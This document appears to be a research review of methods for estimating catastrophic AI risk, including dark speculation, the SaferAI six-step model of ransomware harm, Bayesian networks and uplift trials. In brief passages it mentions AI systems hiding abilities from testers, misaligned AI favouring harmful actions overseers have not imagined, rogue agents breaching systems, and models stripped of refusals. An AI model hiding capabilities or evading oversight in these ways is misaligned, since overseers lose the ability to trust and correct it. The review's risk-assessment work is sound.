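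The evidence for the framework is thin so far. Experts from high-risk industries reviewed it and particularly liked the tracing in both directions. The spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests. Jackson and colleagues call the framework robust and defensible, but Wisakanto is one of their co-authors. Favourable reviews don't show that assessors find more dangers with the framework than without it. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the supplied examples and overlook unusual dangers, and that the method cannot fully address dangers that nobody can foresee.

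### Writing disasters and pricing them

In the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, the same assessors invent a scenario and judge how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues would give these jobs to two separate groups, in a process they call dark speculation.

The idea comes from American terrorism insurance. A federal programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest. Insurers must estimate the property damage, the cost of interrupted business and the medical claims of workers in the area.

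In dark speculation, an agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a similarly detailed narrative about an AI disaster. It passes the narrative to underwriters, who judge risks for insurers, to estimate how likely the disaster is in a given period and how much damage it would do. The agency combines their figures with estimates for disasters that have already occurred, publishes the narrative and the new total, and starts another narrative.

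A good narrative also shows when someone could have prevented the disaster. In the story of the hired laboratory, that might be when the laboratory decides whether to check its customer. The exercise could therefore help prevent disasters even if the underwriters' numbers were poor.

The estimates might well be poor, because the insurance precedent supports only the half of the method that estimates losses. The federal programme mainly asks insurers for those. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers near a street corner in Atlanta, but it has no comparable record for estimating how likely a radioactive bomb is to go off there.

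It is also unclear exactly what the underwriters should price. The precise story, with its date and street corner, has almost no chance of coming true, so they have to consider a class of similar events. One underwriter may consider radioactive car bombs in Atlanta, while another may include any radioactive attack in the United States. If the next narrative concerns Chicago, the underwriter with the broader class will count the same risk twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the events must not overlap for analysts to add them up, but they leave open which details of a narrative matter most.

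### What the model of dark speculation shows

Carpenter and colleagues treat catastrophes as events that arrive at random, much as insurers treat claims. If a certain disaster happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ per year. They then consider an analyst who doesn't use the narratives and notices this disaster only with probability π. On average, the analyst's estimate falls short of the underwriters' by

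(1 − π) × λ × ξ

and the shortfalls for different disasters add up. Suppose the underwriters expect the hired-laboratory attack once in 2,000 years and put the damage at $100 billion. The expected loss is $50 million a year. An analyst with a one in five chance of thinking of the attack would leave out $40 million of it on average. The analyst would also underestimate how much losses could vary from year to year.

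This result measures the analyst against the underwriters, who may themselves be wrong. Carpenter and colleagues assume that random errors in the underwriters' loss estimates cancel out on average, and that the analyst cannot do better than the underwriters. These assumptions make it unsurprising that speculation improves the estimate.

The abstract of *Dark Speculation* presents the independence of writers and underwriters as a lesson from the model, but the paper assumes independence rather than deriving it. The paper does work out when having separate underwriters would help. Suppose the writers produce a story about the end of humanity that a frightened reader would find quite likely. If the underwriters become sufficiently sceptical as the story becomes more extreme, it has little effect on the total. If they share the writers' fears, they may push the total past the point at which a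 regulator would prohibit the technology, and an analyst who had never read the story might do better. Separating the groups doesn't by itself make the underwriters sceptical, but it is still sensible because people who have spent weeks making a story convincing are badly placed to judge its likelihood.

Analysts also have reason to work on several categories of risk at once. Expected losses from different categories add up, so neglecting one leaves a gap however thoroughly analysts study the others. They may also learn less from a tenth story about car bombs than from their first about a power grid. The model treats disasters as independent, although damage to the grid could disrupt financial markets and one successful attack could inspire others. Such links make a very bad year more likely than the model implies. Carpenter and colleagues accept this and think analysts could adapt the model.

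Some researchers distrust the practice of imagining disasters. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the complaint that many claims in this field reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use". Waiting for demonstrated use would be a poor rule for catastrophic risks, because the first use might cause a catastrophe. But the complaint is a good reason to put as much effort into judging scenarios as into writing them.

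### Starting from a known danger

A less ambitious way to extend a list of risks is to vary the ones already on it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) starts with six risks that researchers commonly discuss: CBRN attacks, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. It describes each along seven dimensions.

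| Dimension | What it distinguishes | Chin's entry for CBRN attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm or accident | Intentional |
| Competency | AI succeeds at something harmful or fails at something useful | Competent |
| Entity | Humans, AI or both cause the harm | Humans |
| Polarity | One agent or several interacting agents | Single agent |
| Linearity | A simple chain of causes or feedback and cascades | Linear |
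| Reach | Harm mainly to those involved or also to outsiders | Internalised |
| Order | Direct effects or the consequences of those effects | First-order |

An assessor can change one entry and ask what the new combination would look like. Changing the intent from hostile to non-hostile turns the CBRN attack into an accident in which an honest researcher, with help from a capable AI, makes a virus more dangerous than expected. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, far more than six examples can illustrate, though many may be impossible or harmless. Assessors may also disagree about the entries. Chin classifies the reach of CBRN attacks as internalised, meaning the harm falls mostly on those involved, but most victims of an epidemic would have had no part in the attack.

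Chin also draws pathway maps, which are flowcharts that trace how a risk source leads to harm. For CBRN attacks, the chain runs from the AI system's capability through the release of a dangerous agent to mass injury and death. The maps help assessors see where they could interrupt the chain, but they are not meant to produce probabilities. Because Chin starts from familiar risks, the paper is better evidence that the method organises known dangers than that it discovers new ones.

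Red-teamers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. With open-ended instructions, they may find a danger that nobody has listed, and they have the advantage of observing a real system. Wisakanto and colleagues would use red-teaming results as evidence for individual steps. For instance, if red-teamers got past a filter in 30 per cent of attempts, that figure would help an assessor estimate how often attackers would do so.

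A failed attack proves much less than a successful one, because the testers may not have found the right approach. Wisakanto and colleagues think that red-teamers usually fail to find everything a system can do. Tests of the AI system also leave out much of the world around it. Red-teamers might discover that an agent would write to a commercial laboratory, but not that the laboratory doesn't check its customers.

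In a pre-mortem, people assume that something has already gone wrong and ask why. In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs published a pre-mortem of a hypothetical major terrorist attack that used AI. The attack causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is similar to SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, discussed it in the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*

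Casper expects the attackers to use either a poorly protected commercial model or one that anyone can download. He says that Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading models, has about 15,000 models that users have modified to remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. This is a useful warning to an assessor who has examined only one company's filter. However, the pre-mortem starts from a type of disaster chosen in advance. Casper also bases the likely methods of attack on what companies and government institutes already worry about, mainly biological, chemical and cyber risks. If companies are neglecting conventional attacks, as the article in Breaking Defense implies, a pre-mortem that follows their priorities could miss them too.

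### How could anyone tell that a list is complete?

No method can guarantee a complete list, so someone has to decide when to stop searching. Wisakanto and colleagues leave this decision to the assessors, who must write down their reasons for each aspect. Others can then criticise the decision, but a team cannot record a danger it never thought of. Finding a danger under every heading of a taxonomy doesn't show that the search is complete either, because a heading such as "cybersecurity" can cover many scenarios.

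Two teams that search separately could provide some indirect evidence of how many dangers remain unlisted. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. The same arithmetic works for lists. Suppose each team finds 20 scenarios. If 16 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16 = 25, of which the teams have found 24. If only two are on both lists, the estimated total is 200, of which they have found 38.

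The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Teams that have read the same papers will tend to find the same scenarios and miss the same ones, so a large overlap may only mean that they think alike. Carpenter and colleagues expect writers to favour disasters that resemble familiar ones or belong to fields they know well. They recommend using diverse teams and auditing how the teams choose their scenarios, but accept that every team may still miss some dangers.

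Researchers can also check a method for finding dangers against later events. According to the Harvard Gazette, rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia in 2026. Researchers could see which lists of dangers from 2025 included this possibility. If a list did, that would be modest evidence that the method behind it works, since a danger that has already appeared on a small scale may be easier to foresee than an unprecedented catastrophe.

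Neither Wisakanto and colleagues nor Carpenter and colleagues report testing whether their method finds dangers that other methods miss. Such a test seems feasible. Researchers could give several teams the same AI system, have some use the new methods and others only brainstorm or red-team, and ask outside specialists which of the dangers the teams found are new and plausible. Carpenter and colleagues say the best way to find out whether dark speculation has any value is to try it.

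### Why an incomplete list gives a lower bound

Suppose the scenarios on a list have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000 per year. Scenarios missing from the list can't lower that figure, so the chance of a catastrophe is at least 1 in 1,000 per year. It could be slightly higher or many times higher, and we can't tell which from the list alone.

A lower bound on risk can show that a system is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough. If the limit is 1 in 10,000 and the listed dangers add up to 1 in 1,000, the system exceeds the limit regardless of what is missing from the list. If they add up to 1 in 100,000, the system could still exceed the limit because of dangers that aren't listed. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest leaving an ample margin for unforeseen dangers, but the size of the margin is a matter of judgement.

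The total is a lower bound on the risk only if the assessors have not overestimated the scenarios on the list. They might overestimate them if they always keep the highest estimate, or if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. Overestimates raise the total and omissions lower it, so a published figure could be above or below the true risk.

Incomplete lists also make it hard to compare companies. A company that searches thoroughly will find more scenarios, and may report a higher risk than a careless competitor with an identical product. A regulator who compared their reported risks would reward carelessness unless both companies had to search equally hard.

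Safeguards against the listed scenarios can make the risk estimate more misleading. Suppose the listed scenarios have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000, and so do the missing ones. If a company makes the listed ones ten times less likely, its estimate falls by 90 per cent, but the true risk falls by only about 45 per cent. The true risk would fall even less if attackers switched to methods that aren't on the list. Carpenter and colleagues raise the possibility that misaligned AI systems might similarly favour harmful actions their overseers have not imagined. They therefore suggest keeping some narratives secret, although this would make it harder for analysts to share and combine them.

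## How can a test score be turned into an estimate of harm?

Suppose an AI system solves 22 of the 40 hacking puzzles in a standard test. Its developer may also have a list of ways criminals could use such a system. The developer still can't tell from the score and the list how much damage to expect.

Most AI companies avoid the question by setting capability thresholds, levels of skill at which they add safeguards. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe a more direct alternative, limiting the risk itself. For example, a company might decide that the likelihood of cybercriminals using its system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. Koessler and colleagues consider such limits more principled, but to apply one, a company has to work out what people would do with the system's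 abilities and how much damage would follow.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) propose a six-step method for turning a test score into an estimate of harm in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. Most of them work at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

### Six steps from a scenario to a sum of money

1. Analysts choose scenarios, each with an actor, a target and a vector, meaning a method of attack. In one scenario, criminal gangs attack small firms with ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

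2. They split each scenario into numbers that someone can estimate. These are the number of actors, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step of an attack, and the damage that a successful attack does.

3. They estimate these numbers for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. This is the baseline, and it comes from past attacks, incident reports and expert review.

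4. They choose key risk indicators, which are measurable quantities that provide indirect evidence about the numbers in the risk model. Red-teaming results and incident reports could serve, but Murray and colleagues use benchmarks (standard sets of tasks), because these are cheap and anyone can repeat them on the next AI system.

5. They work out how the numbers change with the benchmark score. To do this, they rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each task, they ask experts to imagine an AI system that reliably solves it and everything easier, but usually fails at anything harder. The experts then estimate each number in the risk model for attackers who have that system. Joining up the answers gives a curve from score to estimate.

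6. They combine the estimates into a figure for annual harm, using a Monte Carlo simulation to keep track of the uncertainty.

The second step, splitting an attack into stages, involves a trade-off. It is easier to judge whether a gang can get into a firm's network than whether a whole attack will succeed, and a detailed risk model shows where attackers get stuck. But experts may imagine different methods for the same stage, in which case their combined answers might not describe any attack that could really happen. The split also leaves out routes that nobody wrote down. Engineers often add a "leak" term to cover such routes, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity, so their totals exclude any harm from those routes.

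Attackers can complete some steps in more than one way. If a gang can try two independent routes into a network, with success probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If trying one route rules out the other, perhaps because the victim would notice, the gang's chance of getting in is at most 0.3.

### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. They describe ransomware gangs that have to complete five steps in every attack.

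| Number in the risk model | Without AI | With AI | Multiplies harm by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 150 | 1.50 | 24% |
| Attempts per gang per year | 10 | 15 | 1.50 | 24% |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 | 9% |
| Chance of running malicious code there | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.40 | 20% |
| Chance of gaining administrator rights | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 13% |
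| Chance of spreading to other computers | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 11% |
| Chance of locking the files | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million | 1.00 | 0% |
| Expected harm per year | $30 million | about $165 million | 5.5 | |

Without AI, the gangs make 100 × 10 = 1,000 attempts a year. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.03, so about 30 succeed and do $30 million of damage. With AI, they make 2,250 attempts, of which 7.35 per cent, or about 165, succeed and do $165 million of damage.

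Multiplying the probabilities of the steps doesn't require the steps to be independent, as long as each probability is the chance of success for a gang that has already completed the earlier steps. Such a gang is probably more skilled than average, and the later probabilities should reflect this.

More attempts make the harm 2.25 times larger, and a better chance of success makes it 2.45 times larger. Together they produce the 5.5-fold rise. No single number in the table goes up by more than half, so someone who looked at only one of them might not be alarmed.

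The number of dollars each change adds depends on the order in which the changes happen. The extra gangs add $15 million if they arrive before anything else changes, but $55 million if they arrive last, when every attack is already more likely to succeed. The last column of the table avoids this problem by using logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Each share is the logarithm of that row's multiplier divided by the logarithm of 5.5, so it is the same in any order (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). Murray and colleagues use this calculation in their study of cyberattacks and derive it from Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors.

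These shares explain why the harm grew, but they are a poor guide to which step to defend against. Locking the files accounts for none of the rise, yet if firms protected their files well enough to cut that step's success rate from one in two to one in 20, the harm would fall to about $17 million, less than before the gangs had AI.

### Monte Carlo simulation and false precision

The exact product in the example is $165,375,000, which is too precise for a figure made from guesses. Suppose each of the eight numbers in the "with AI" column could be 20 per cent higher or lower. A simple Monte Carlo simulation flips a coin for each number, raises it by 20 per cent on heads or lowers it by 20 per cent on tails, multiplies the results and records the product. It repeats this thousands of times.

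In about 71 per cent of runs, the total is between $94 million and $211 million, because high and low values partly cancel out. In one run out of 256, all eight coins come up heads and the total is $711 million. Murray and colleagues replace the coins with a curve fitted to each expert's best guess and plausible range. The result is a spread of totals, which shows the uncertainty that a single figure would leave out.

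Each run calculates the average harm per year under one set of assumptions, without simulating good and bad years. The spread between runs therefore reflects uncertainty about the average, not variation from year to year. Suppose a disaster happens once in 1,000 years and costs $1 trillion. If the experts agreed on both numbers, every run would give $1 billion a year, although the real loss would be zero in almost every year. So if 10 per cent of runs exceed $1 billion, that doesn't mean there is a 10 per cent chance of losing more than $1 billion next year.

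Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks that consist mostly of rare, extreme losses, and they recommend modelling those separately. This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk. The $165 million in the worked example comes from about 165 attacks that cost $1 million each, which is far below the $1 billion in a single incident that SB 53 counts as a catastrophe.

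### When the numbers move together

The simulation flipped a separate coin for each of the eight numbers. If one coin decided them all, half the runs would give $711 million and half $28 million. The average would be $369 million instead of $165 million, even though each number in the table would have the same range. Correlation between the numbers therefore affects the average as well as the spread.

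There are good reasons to expect correlation. Murray and colleagues point out that more attackers would probably try if attacks were more likely to succeed. Bigger ransoms would also attract more gangs. If the experts have underestimated how well an AI system writes malicious code, several step probabilities are too low at once.

Estimating these correlations would take a lot of work. A risk model with 5 parameters has 10 pairs that might be correlated, and one with 10 parameters has 45. The scenario of ransomware against small firms has 10 parameters, and Murray and colleagues already asked each expert for 50 estimates, one for each parameter at each of five levels of AI capability. Asking about every pair at every level would add 225 more.

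Murray and colleagues used simple methods to account for some of the links between uncertain quantities. Each step's probability depends on success at the step before, and the estimates depend on the benchmark score. In each run of the simulation, all the values come from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates aren't mixed with an optimist's. This preserves the differences between experts but doesn't correct errors they share, and it doesn't link the number of gangs to their profits. Copulas, mathematical functions that tie uncertain quantities together without changing the range of any of them, could add such links, but Murray and colleagues left them out to keep the method simple.

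They expect that as risk models grow, whether testing reveals everything an AI system can do will matter more than any other parameter. If testers fail to bring out some of the system's abilities, or the system hides them, the estimates in every scenario will be too low at once.

### Nine cyberattack scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. It groups attackers using a scale developed by the think tank RAND, from OC1 for amateurs to OC5 for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

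| Attackers | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and fraudulent business emails |
| OC2 | Stealing data with purchased passwords; breaking into networks and selling the access |
| OC3 | Overloading servers with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small infrastructure sites; sabotage of large ones |
| OC5 | Espionage against governments and defence companies |

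The steps of each attack come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' aims into 14 tactics. In the nine risk models, a tactic either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack. The models can't represent messier real attacks, such as one where an intruder gets in but leaves traces that make it harder to stay hidden later.

Murray and colleagues looked at about two dozen benchmarks to find indicators. They rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system to mark the answers. Of the two they kept, Cybench has 40 puzzles from "capture the flag" hacking competitions, in subjects such as cryptography and web security, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues generally used Cybench for parameters that involve cryptography or the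 creative use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting weaknesses in working systems.

They compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The "state of the art" level is AI as of October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55 per cent of Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent solved 12.5 per cent of BountyBench. The "saturated" level is an imaginary AI system that reliably solves every task in both benchmarks.

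Saturation is a weakness of any method built on benchmarks. Once an AI system solves every task in a benchmark, its score can't rise, so the method gives the same estimate for that system and a much more capable successor. Murray and colleagues therefore chose benchmarks that AI systems were still far from completing. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved only 12.5 per cent of Cybench. Such benchmarks don't stay difficult for long, though. Analysts can switch to a harder one, but they then have to ask the experts for new estimates.

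The method also assumes that an AI system that can solve a hard task can solve all the easier ones. Real systems sometimes fail an easier task and pass a harder one, so the analysts have to approximate where a system belongs on the scale.

### What the cyber risk models estimated

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The estimates were significantly higher still at the saturated level, but also less certain, because the experts were judging AI systems that nobody had yet observed.

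Phishing had the largest estimated increase from 2025 AI systems. The estimators thought AI already helped attackers research their victims and write personalized messages. This is plausible, but neither benchmark tests how well an AI system deceives people. The largest estimate therefore depends on using scores on hacking puzzles to guess how well a system writes emails.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms. Part of the explanation is that the estimators thought the AI tools of 2025 might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. The rest seems to come from the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a curve called a PERT distribution, whose mean is

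(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6

Murray and colleagues found that their estimators often gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the results. In an invented example, damage that is at least $0.2 million, most likely $1 million and at most $25 million has a mean of $4.9 million. If an estimator keeps the most likely value but lowers the maximum to $3 million, the mean drops to $1.2 million. Expected harm then falls by three quarters, although nobody has given a reason to think that attacks would do less damage.

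In eight of the nine scenarios, AI systems playing the part of cybersecurity experts made the estimates. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in the remaining scenario, ransomware against small firms. Some of the increases they expected were more than ten times as large as those the simulated experts expected, a bigger difference than the entire 5.5-fold rise in the worked example.

The main cause of the increases varied across the nine scenarios. In some it was more attackers, and in others it was a better chance of success or greater damage. It was never the number of attempts per attacker, because the estimators thought that the risk of getting caught and a lack of infrastructure would hold attackers back. Among the steps of an attack, AI generally helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code and doing the final damage, although in some scenarios the estimated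 chance of getting in fell.

Harm can also rise suddenly when AI removes a bottleneck. In the scenario of sabotage at large infrastructure sites, the estimators thought that 2025 AI couldn't meaningfully help with sophisticated exploits, but that a system able to complete the benchmarks probably could.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They think the main benefit of publishing numbers is the disagreement that follows. If an analyst thinks the harm in the worked example should be $50 million, others can ask them which of the eight numbers is wrong. Critics have much less to examine when a company describes the uplift as "significant".

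### Attackers and defenders who never react

In the nine risk models, attackers get better AI while defences stay as they were in the baseline. Murray and colleagues justify this partly by saying that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This may be true at first, but the estimates cover a whole year, and some defenders would use the same AI systems to find and fix their own weaknesses. In the worked example, if better defences halved an attacker's chance of getting into a network, the harm would fall from $165 million to $83 million.

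Attackers also adapt. Murray and colleagues mention the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to lock victims' files as well as steal data, but now increasingly only steals data. A risk model that treats file locking as a required step would miss those attacks. Higher profits could also attract more gangs, until victims spent more on security or the police gave the gangs more attention. A static model's estimate could therefore be too high or too low, and there is no general rule for which.

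The nine risk models also assume that attackers can use everything the AI system can do, as if it had no safeguards. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that attackers get such access. This factor should apply only to the harm that AI adds. In the worked example, the gangs do $30 million of damage without AI, and AI adds about $135 million. Safeguards that prevented four fifths of the added harm would reduce the total from about $165 million to $57 million.

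An alternative is to describe the AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask them to estimate the total annual damage, which lets them allow for defenders' reactions and for attack routes missing from the list of steps. This direct estimate might well be more accurate, but it wouldn't show their reasoning, and two experts could give the same total while imagining quite different attacks. Asking for both the total and an estimate for each step would be more informative, because a large gap between the total and the product of the steps would suggest that the risk model had left something out.

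### Adding defences and a limit to the network

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, start from the decision the estimate is meant to inform, which is whether an AI system raises cyber risk past a limit that society would tolerate. They propose using a Bayesian network to assess this.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is something uncertain and each arrow shows that one thing influences another. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. Murray and colleagues also represent their scenarios as Bayesian networks, but Jackson and colleagues include nodes for defensive measures and a final node for the limit itself, with states such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable".

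In an invented example, analysts use a small network to estimate the chance that annual losses from AI-assisted phishing will exceed a regulator's limit. They think there is a 40 per cent chance that a new AI system writes scam emails as well as an expert, and a 70 per cent chance that most firms have strong defences. They treat the two as independent and estimate the chance of exceeding the limit for each of the four combinations.

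| AI system's scam emails | Defences | Chance that losses exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert level | Weak | 60% |
| Expert level | Strong | 20% |
| Below expert level | Weak | 10% |
| Below expert level | Strong | 2% |

Weighting each row by how likely it is gives an overall chance of about 15 per cent. If a test then shows that the emails are at expert level, only the top two rows remain possible and the chance rises to 32 per cent. If a survey also finds that defences are strong, the chance falls to 20 per cent. The regulator can use these figures to see what better defences would achieve before anyone pays for them.

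Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome to its likely causes. If losses exceed the limit, the chance that defences were weak rises from 30 to 58 per cent. Jackson and colleagues call this diagnostic reasoning, and it helps analysts see which combinations of events are most likely to take the risk past a limit.

They would fill in the tables with test results, incident data and expert opinion. An expert's estimate can count as a number of imaginary observations. For instance, an expert might think that 40 per cent of scam emails get past a filter, and analysts might give this estimate the weight of ten observations. If 21 out of 30 emails then get through in a test, the combined estimate is (4 + 21) / 40, or 62.5 per cent. Jackson and colleagues suggest basing the weight on the expert's own confidence, but an overconfident expert would then count for too much.

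They prefer Bayesian networks to fault trees, which are hard to update as AI changes, and to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs established historical data. Their objection to Monte Carlo simulation isn't very convincing. Murray and colleagues ran Monte Carlo simulations on Bayesian networks using experts' estimates, so analysts don't have to choose between the two techniques.

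Jackson and colleagues also say that Bayesian networks can give meaningful results when data are scarce. Ecologists have used them where field data were missing, and maritime researchers have used them for ship collisions, which are rare. These uses show that the approach is practical, but a network will produce a probability from whatever numbers analysts put in its tables, even if those numbers are bad.

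Adding nodes makes the tables harder to fill. A node with two influences that can each take two values needs four probabilities, as in the phishing example. With five such influences it needs 32, and with ten, 1,024. Jackson and colleagues expect researchers to begin with small or medium-sized networks that answer narrow questions. Someone also has to keep a network's structure up to date, as well as its numbers, because a new kind of attack may require new nodes.

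As with any risk estimate, someone still has to decide whether a 15 per cent chance of exceeding the limit is too high. Jackson and colleagues leave that decision to society.

### Which design suits which question?

The six-step method is better for estimating future harm. Before a company builds its next AI system, it can estimate how much more damage to expect if that system solves harder tasks, and whether the increase would come from more attacks or a higher success rate. This is possible because the experts have already made estimates for higher scores. The result is in dollars, so an insurer or a government can compare it with other losses.

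Jackson and colleagues' design is better for a regulator who has already set a limit and receives new evidence from many sources. It can show what a stronger defence would achieve, or how much one surprising test result should change the estimate. Murray and colleagues' less flexible networks can give the overall chance that an attack succeeds, but they can't reliably show how failure at one step should change the estimate for another.

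Analysts could combine the designs by adding defences and a limit to the nine risk models. The larger networks would be more realistic, but experts would have to supply many more numbers. The six-step method already takes an expert up to a month of part-time work per risk model. For now, that method has stronger evidence behind it because its developers have published results that others can criticise. Jackson and colleagues mainly explain how to build a network, using phishing as their case study, and don't propose a definitive threshold.

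### Why loss of control is harder

Murray and colleagues believe their method also applies to biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, because each involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a harm that analysts can measure. So far, they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks.

Biological attacks fit the structure fairly well. For the small group in the rented laboratory, analysts could estimate how many such groups exist, how often they attempt an attack, and how likely they are to obtain, grow and release a virus. But analysts would have far fewer past attacks to learn from than in cybercrime, and fewer experts who know both biology and AI.

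It is less clear that this approach works for loss of control. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is no baseline in the usual sense, because people can't lose control of an AI system in a world without AI. An uplift of 5.5 times is meaningless if the baseline is zero. Analysts would have to estimate the absolute probability instead, which the cyber report describes as a different challenge even for a human attack that has never occurred before.

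The indicators are a problem too, because Cybench and BountyBench measure only capabilities, while loss of control also depends on propensities.

Even the meaning of the first two numbers in the risk model is unclear. A company might run a thousand copies of one AI system, and analysts could count these as a thousand actors or as one. The copies share the same training and probably the same flaws, so they could all fail together.

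## Where do the probabilities come from, and how can they be checked?

Analysts need dozens of numbers to model a single kind of attack with the six-step method. They can get some from records of past incidents or from experiments. For the rest, they ask experts, or AI systems playing the part of experts. When a catastrophe has never happened, nobody can check the estimates against an outcome, so their reliability depends heavily on how good these sources are.

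### Incident records

Cybercrime leaves many records, and Murray and colleagues used figures from police, government agencies, security companies and the trade press for their baselines. These records are much less useful for measuring AI's effect, because they often record an attack but not the attackers' tools. Jackson and colleagues note that public lists of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's contribution even when other sources confirm it. Sources also differ widely on how much damage attacks did.

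Data on attacks made without AI is also getting harder to find. Murray and colleagues could mostly use data from before attackers widely adopted AI. In a few years most attackers may use it, and analysts won't be able to tell how many attacks would have happened without it. Jackson and colleagues think researchers may then be able to measure uplift only by experiment.

### What can a trial with 153 novices show?

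In an uplift trial, researchers set people a difficult task, let a random half of them use AI, and compare the two groups' results. A benchmark can't replace this because it measures how well an AI system answers, but not whether a beginner knows what to ask or can follow the advice in a laboratory.

Hands-on trials in biology have been rare, and most were short or had ten participants or fewer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices attempt synthetic biology laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses. They registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

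About four of the novices with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of those without it (6.6 per cent).

There was no clear difference between the groups, but with so few successes, chance could hide a large effect. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates. The result is therefore compatible with AI nearly tripling a novice's chances of success or greatly reducing them. Researchers would need more than 300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate.

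We learn more about the success rate itself. By similar arithmetic, the true rate for novices with AI was probably below 13 per cent. After this trial, an analyst who had assumed that half of novices could complete such a sequence with mid-2025 AI would have good reason to lower that number.

Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They made this estimate after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned. The uncertainty grows when a risk model multiplies the estimates for several steps. If an attack had three such steps and AI helped equally with each, the whole attack would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, with a range from 0.4 to 18.

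The novices used AI systems from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The result also doesn't apply directly to the small group in the rented laboratory, whose members already know some biology. They might gain more than a novice because they can make better use of advice, or less because they need less of it.

### How experts arrive at a number

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes how it usually works. Experts receive the same briefing, and each writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the estimates and reasons, and the experts revise their estimates. They repeat this process until the estimates settle. Anonymity makes experts less likely to defer to a famous colleague, and the written reasons can reveal that someone misread the question.

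Murray and colleagues used a variant called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in that range. For example, an expert might put a gang's chance of getting into a network between 30 and 70 per cent, with a best guess of 50, and be 80 per cent confident in the range. The experts then meet to discuss their differences before each gives a final estimate alone.

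For a scenario in which ransomware is used against small firms, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, led the discussion. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without AI, so the expert may have overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the hypothetical AI system was.

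Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' opinions. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts seem much better than others at judging their own uncertainty. Even a perfect correlation would not show that the group was right.

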